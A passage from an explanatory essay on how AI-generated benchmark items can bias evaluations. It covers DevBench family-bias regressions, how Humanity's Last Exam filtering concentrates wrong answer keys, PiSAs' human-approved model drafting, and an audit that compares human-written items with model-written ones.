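Two people reviewed each item without knowing which model had written it. They most often rejected items because the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect", a flaw similar to the tidiness that makes invented meetings and emails recognizable. The final set had 597, 601 and 602 items from the three models.

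To look for favoritism, the researchers fitted a regression to the results of nine tested models:

log-odds of passing = tested model + generator + language + task type + length + δ × (1 if the tested model and generator share a developer, otherwise 0)

The first two terms account for how strong each model is and how easy each generator's items are, so δ measures the advantage a model gets on items written by its own family. This is the small, statistically insignificant family advantage reported earlier, but the paper gives no value or confidence interval for it, so readers cannot tell how large an advantage the data rule out. For one model that passes about 40 percent of the items, comparing 600 items from its own family with 1,200 others has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. Pooling several models makes the regression more precise, but GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 43.5 to 43.3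 percent, so even a tiny family advantage could have decided first place.

The correlations of at least 0.91 between the rankings on each generator's items also don't rule out some self-bias. If one model out of nine moves up three places and three others each drop one, the correlation is 0.90.

The result seems to conflict with PROBE, where GPT-5 found the evidence far more reliably in data from OpenAI models than in data from Claude. Several differences could explain this:

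- *DevBench* runs the code. A completion can look nothing like the generator's and still pass.
- The generators are much older than the tested models. GPT-5.5 may have few habits in common with GPT-4o.
- *DevBench* compared nine models, while PROBE reported results for GPT-5 alone.
- *DevBench* items average 58 lines of code, while a PROBE sample is as long as a novel and gives a generator's style much more room to show.

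Scores based on running the code can still be biased, because the generators also wrote the hidden checks. Their instructions required at least one check for an edge case that the comments did not state explicitly, and a model related to the generator might be more likely to handle that case. *DevBench* also scores how closely each completion resembles the generator's own. Repeating the regression with those scores would help show how much the choice of scoring matters.

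### An advantage that mixing cannot reveal

If every model scored 10 points higher on any model-written item than on a comparable item written by a person, scores on all three parts of *DevBench* would be 10 points too high. The regression would still show no favoritism and the rankings would still agree perfectly, because both checks compare model-written sets only with each other.

The *DevBench* paper acknowledges part of this problem. Models from different developers share much of their training data, so using several generators cannot remove the patterns they have in common. The best model passed only 43.5 percent of the items, so the test is not easy. But without human-written items for comparison, nobody can say whether using model-written items raised that score by about ten points or hardly at all.

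General inflation of this kind would not change the ranking, but it could lift a coding assistant over a fixed pass mark.

### Filtering questions with models

Humanity's Last Exam used people to write the questions and models to help filter them. An expert first had to test each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing.

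The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions. About 6,000 became candidates for the final exam, and 2,500 of the approved questions are public. The organizers keep another set private to detect models trained on the public one.

As in *SchemeArena*, this kind of selection lowers the scores of the models used for it. Suppose two equally good models each answer 20 percent of the submitted questions correctly, including 15 percent that both answer correctly. If the first model is the filter, it removes the 20 percent it can answer and scores zero on the rest. The second model still answers 5 of every 80 remaining questions, or about 6 percent, so it appears better even though the two are equally good.

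The organizers say the low scores are partly by design. Models of that period still scored above zero, from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 8.0 percent for o1, because a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly later. The organizers therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Models released after the exam could not have been used to filter its questions, so they had an advantage over models that were, though probably not a large one. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8 percent, only 3.7 points more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it may have shared some of the older models' weaknesses. The higher scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.6 percent) and GPT-5 (25.3 percent) must mostly reflect real improvement, unless those models had trained on the public questions. An author can avoid the problem by leaving the filter models out of the ranking or marking their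 scores.

### How a filter collects wrong answer keys

A wrong key can make an easy question look hard, as may have happened in *ELAIPBENCH*, so the filter lets it through.

Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and the models never happened to match one. All 3,500 of those questions would pass the filter. If 13,000 questions passed in total, only 9,500 of them would be sound, and the share with a wrong key would have risen from 5 to 27 percent. In general,

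share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share before filtering and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail. As models improve, f falls and the problem gets worse. If f were 5 percent instead of the 14 percent in this example, more than half of the surviving questions would have a wrong key. (Many attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and the reviewers will have caught some errors, so these figures do not describe the finished exam.)

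Later audits suggest that many errors survived. In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicts about 29 percent of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The listed answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists expect to be solid. The exam's organizers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. Expert disagreement does not always mean that the listed answer is wrong, and the error rate may be lower in mathematics, which makes up 41 percent of the exam.

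A better procedure would have a second expert answer each surviving question without seeing the answer key. Models could help choose which questions to examine first. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, either they share a mistake or the key is wrong, and a person should check which is the case.

### Models suggest and people approve

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives models a large role without letting them decide the correct answers. The benchmark tests whether AI agents shared by a team reveal private information to the wrong colleagues or use it for the wrong purpose. It has 265 scenarios in nine groups, such as scheduling meetings and discharging hospital patients.

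The researchers wrote a set of decision rules for each group, based on real regulations or procedures. In the hospital scenarios, a patient who is not yet stable must stay. A stable patient who needs help walking can go home with health services if there is support at home. A program applied the rules to each possible combination of facts to determine the correct decision. An AI assistant drafted content such as user profiles and wording, and the researchers reviewed each batch. As with the human-written answer keys of *CORE-100*, a model's error about the right decision is unlikely to become the official answer.

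Models also check the rules and wording for faults. Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-120b each review every component three times and recommend keeping, changing or removing parts of it, but a person decides. To measure how much the models miss, Gupta and colleagues planted 105 defects in one set of rules. At least one of the models caught 83 percent of the easy defects, 74 percent of the medium ones and 60 percent of the hard ones, such as a wrong legal limit. Neither model flagged any of 15 sound examples, but with so few examples the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. The models are useful as a first check, but a person who checked only what they flagged would have missed 40 percent of the hard defects.

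The team also released a tool for writing new scenarios. A model's suggestions in the tool "remain editable and require author approval", and the tool records which source document supports each rule and piece of evidence.

Approval does not cover every label. Gemma-3-27B decided many of the labels marking which colleagues may know a given fact. It voted in the roles of three people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. On a sample of these labels, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83.5 percent of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 92.2 percent of the time on similar questions.

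Two choices make it harder to rule out generator bias. Qwen3.6-27B is both a reviewer and one of the eight tested models. The paper's statement on AI use also mentions "an AI assistant" without naming it, so readers of the statement cannot tell whether one of the tested models, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot, helped write the benchmark.

### An audit that any author can run

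An author can estimate how much a generator gains by keeping records and writing some of the items without a model.

The records come first, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. A provenance record states who wrote and checked each part of an item. For a version of the lighthouse question, it might look like this:

| Part of the item | Written by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Seed topic | a person | nobody |
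| Question text | a person, then reworded by model A | the same person |
| Reference answer | a person, from a printed history | a second person |
| Distractors | model A | a second person |
| Difficulty label | model B | nobody |

The record should also include the exact version of each model, the prompt, and any models used as filters. *DevBench* could test for family bias only because its team knew which model wrote each item.

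The human-written items should differ from the model-written ones only in who wrote them. The benchmark's author can list the seed topics first, assign each at random to a person or to the model, and use the same instructions and review for both. If people choose their own topics, a difference in scores might come from the topics rather than from who wrote the items.

The author then gives all the items to the generator and several other models. Suppose these are the results:

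| Items | Generator's score | Average of the other models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Human-written | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Difference | 18 | 10 | 8 |

The generator leads by 4 points on the human-written items, which is the best available estimate of its real advantage. It leads by 12 on its own items, so its own items inflate its lead by an estimated 12 − 4 = 8 points. This is the self-bias measure of Yuan and colleagues, using differences instead of ratios. The other models' rise of 10 points is an estimate of general score inflation, which cannot be detected with a mixture of generators.

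The other models should come from different developers. A close relative of the generator may gain from the same items, which would raise the average and hide part of the favoritism. The author can measure family bias separately by comparing the generator's relatives with the outside models.

Small samples are the main practical difficulty. On a single item, the generator scores 0 or 100 and the average of the others falls somewhere in between. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible, the margin of error for the estimated favor is about

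1.96 × 40 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of items in each group. With 200 in each group, the margin is 7.8 points, so an estimate of 8 would only just stand out from zero. With 800, it is 3.9 points. An author who can afford only 50 human-written items would have a margin of about 16 points and could detect only extreme favoritism.

Differences in difficulty can distort the gaps as well as the ratios. A third set of items, written by another developer's model, helps with this. If the generator's lead is 12 points on its own items and about 4 on both other sets, self-bias is the likely explanation. If the lead is 12 points on both model-written sets, the generator may simply be better at the kind of question that models write.

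### What conferences ask authors to disclose

Publication rules could make such records routine. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires dataset submissions to its 2026 evaluations and datasets track to include a description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. It asks for the format's "Responsible AI" fields as well as the basic ones. Authors whose main contribution is a benchmark suite or a data generator must also submit working code, which lets reviewers inspect how the suite or generator works.

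The track's own guidelines do not require authors to say which items a model wrote, although the main conference's rules also apply. An author could meet the track's requirements with one general statement that a model helped. That would not be enough for the gap comparison, which needs the generator's name on each item.
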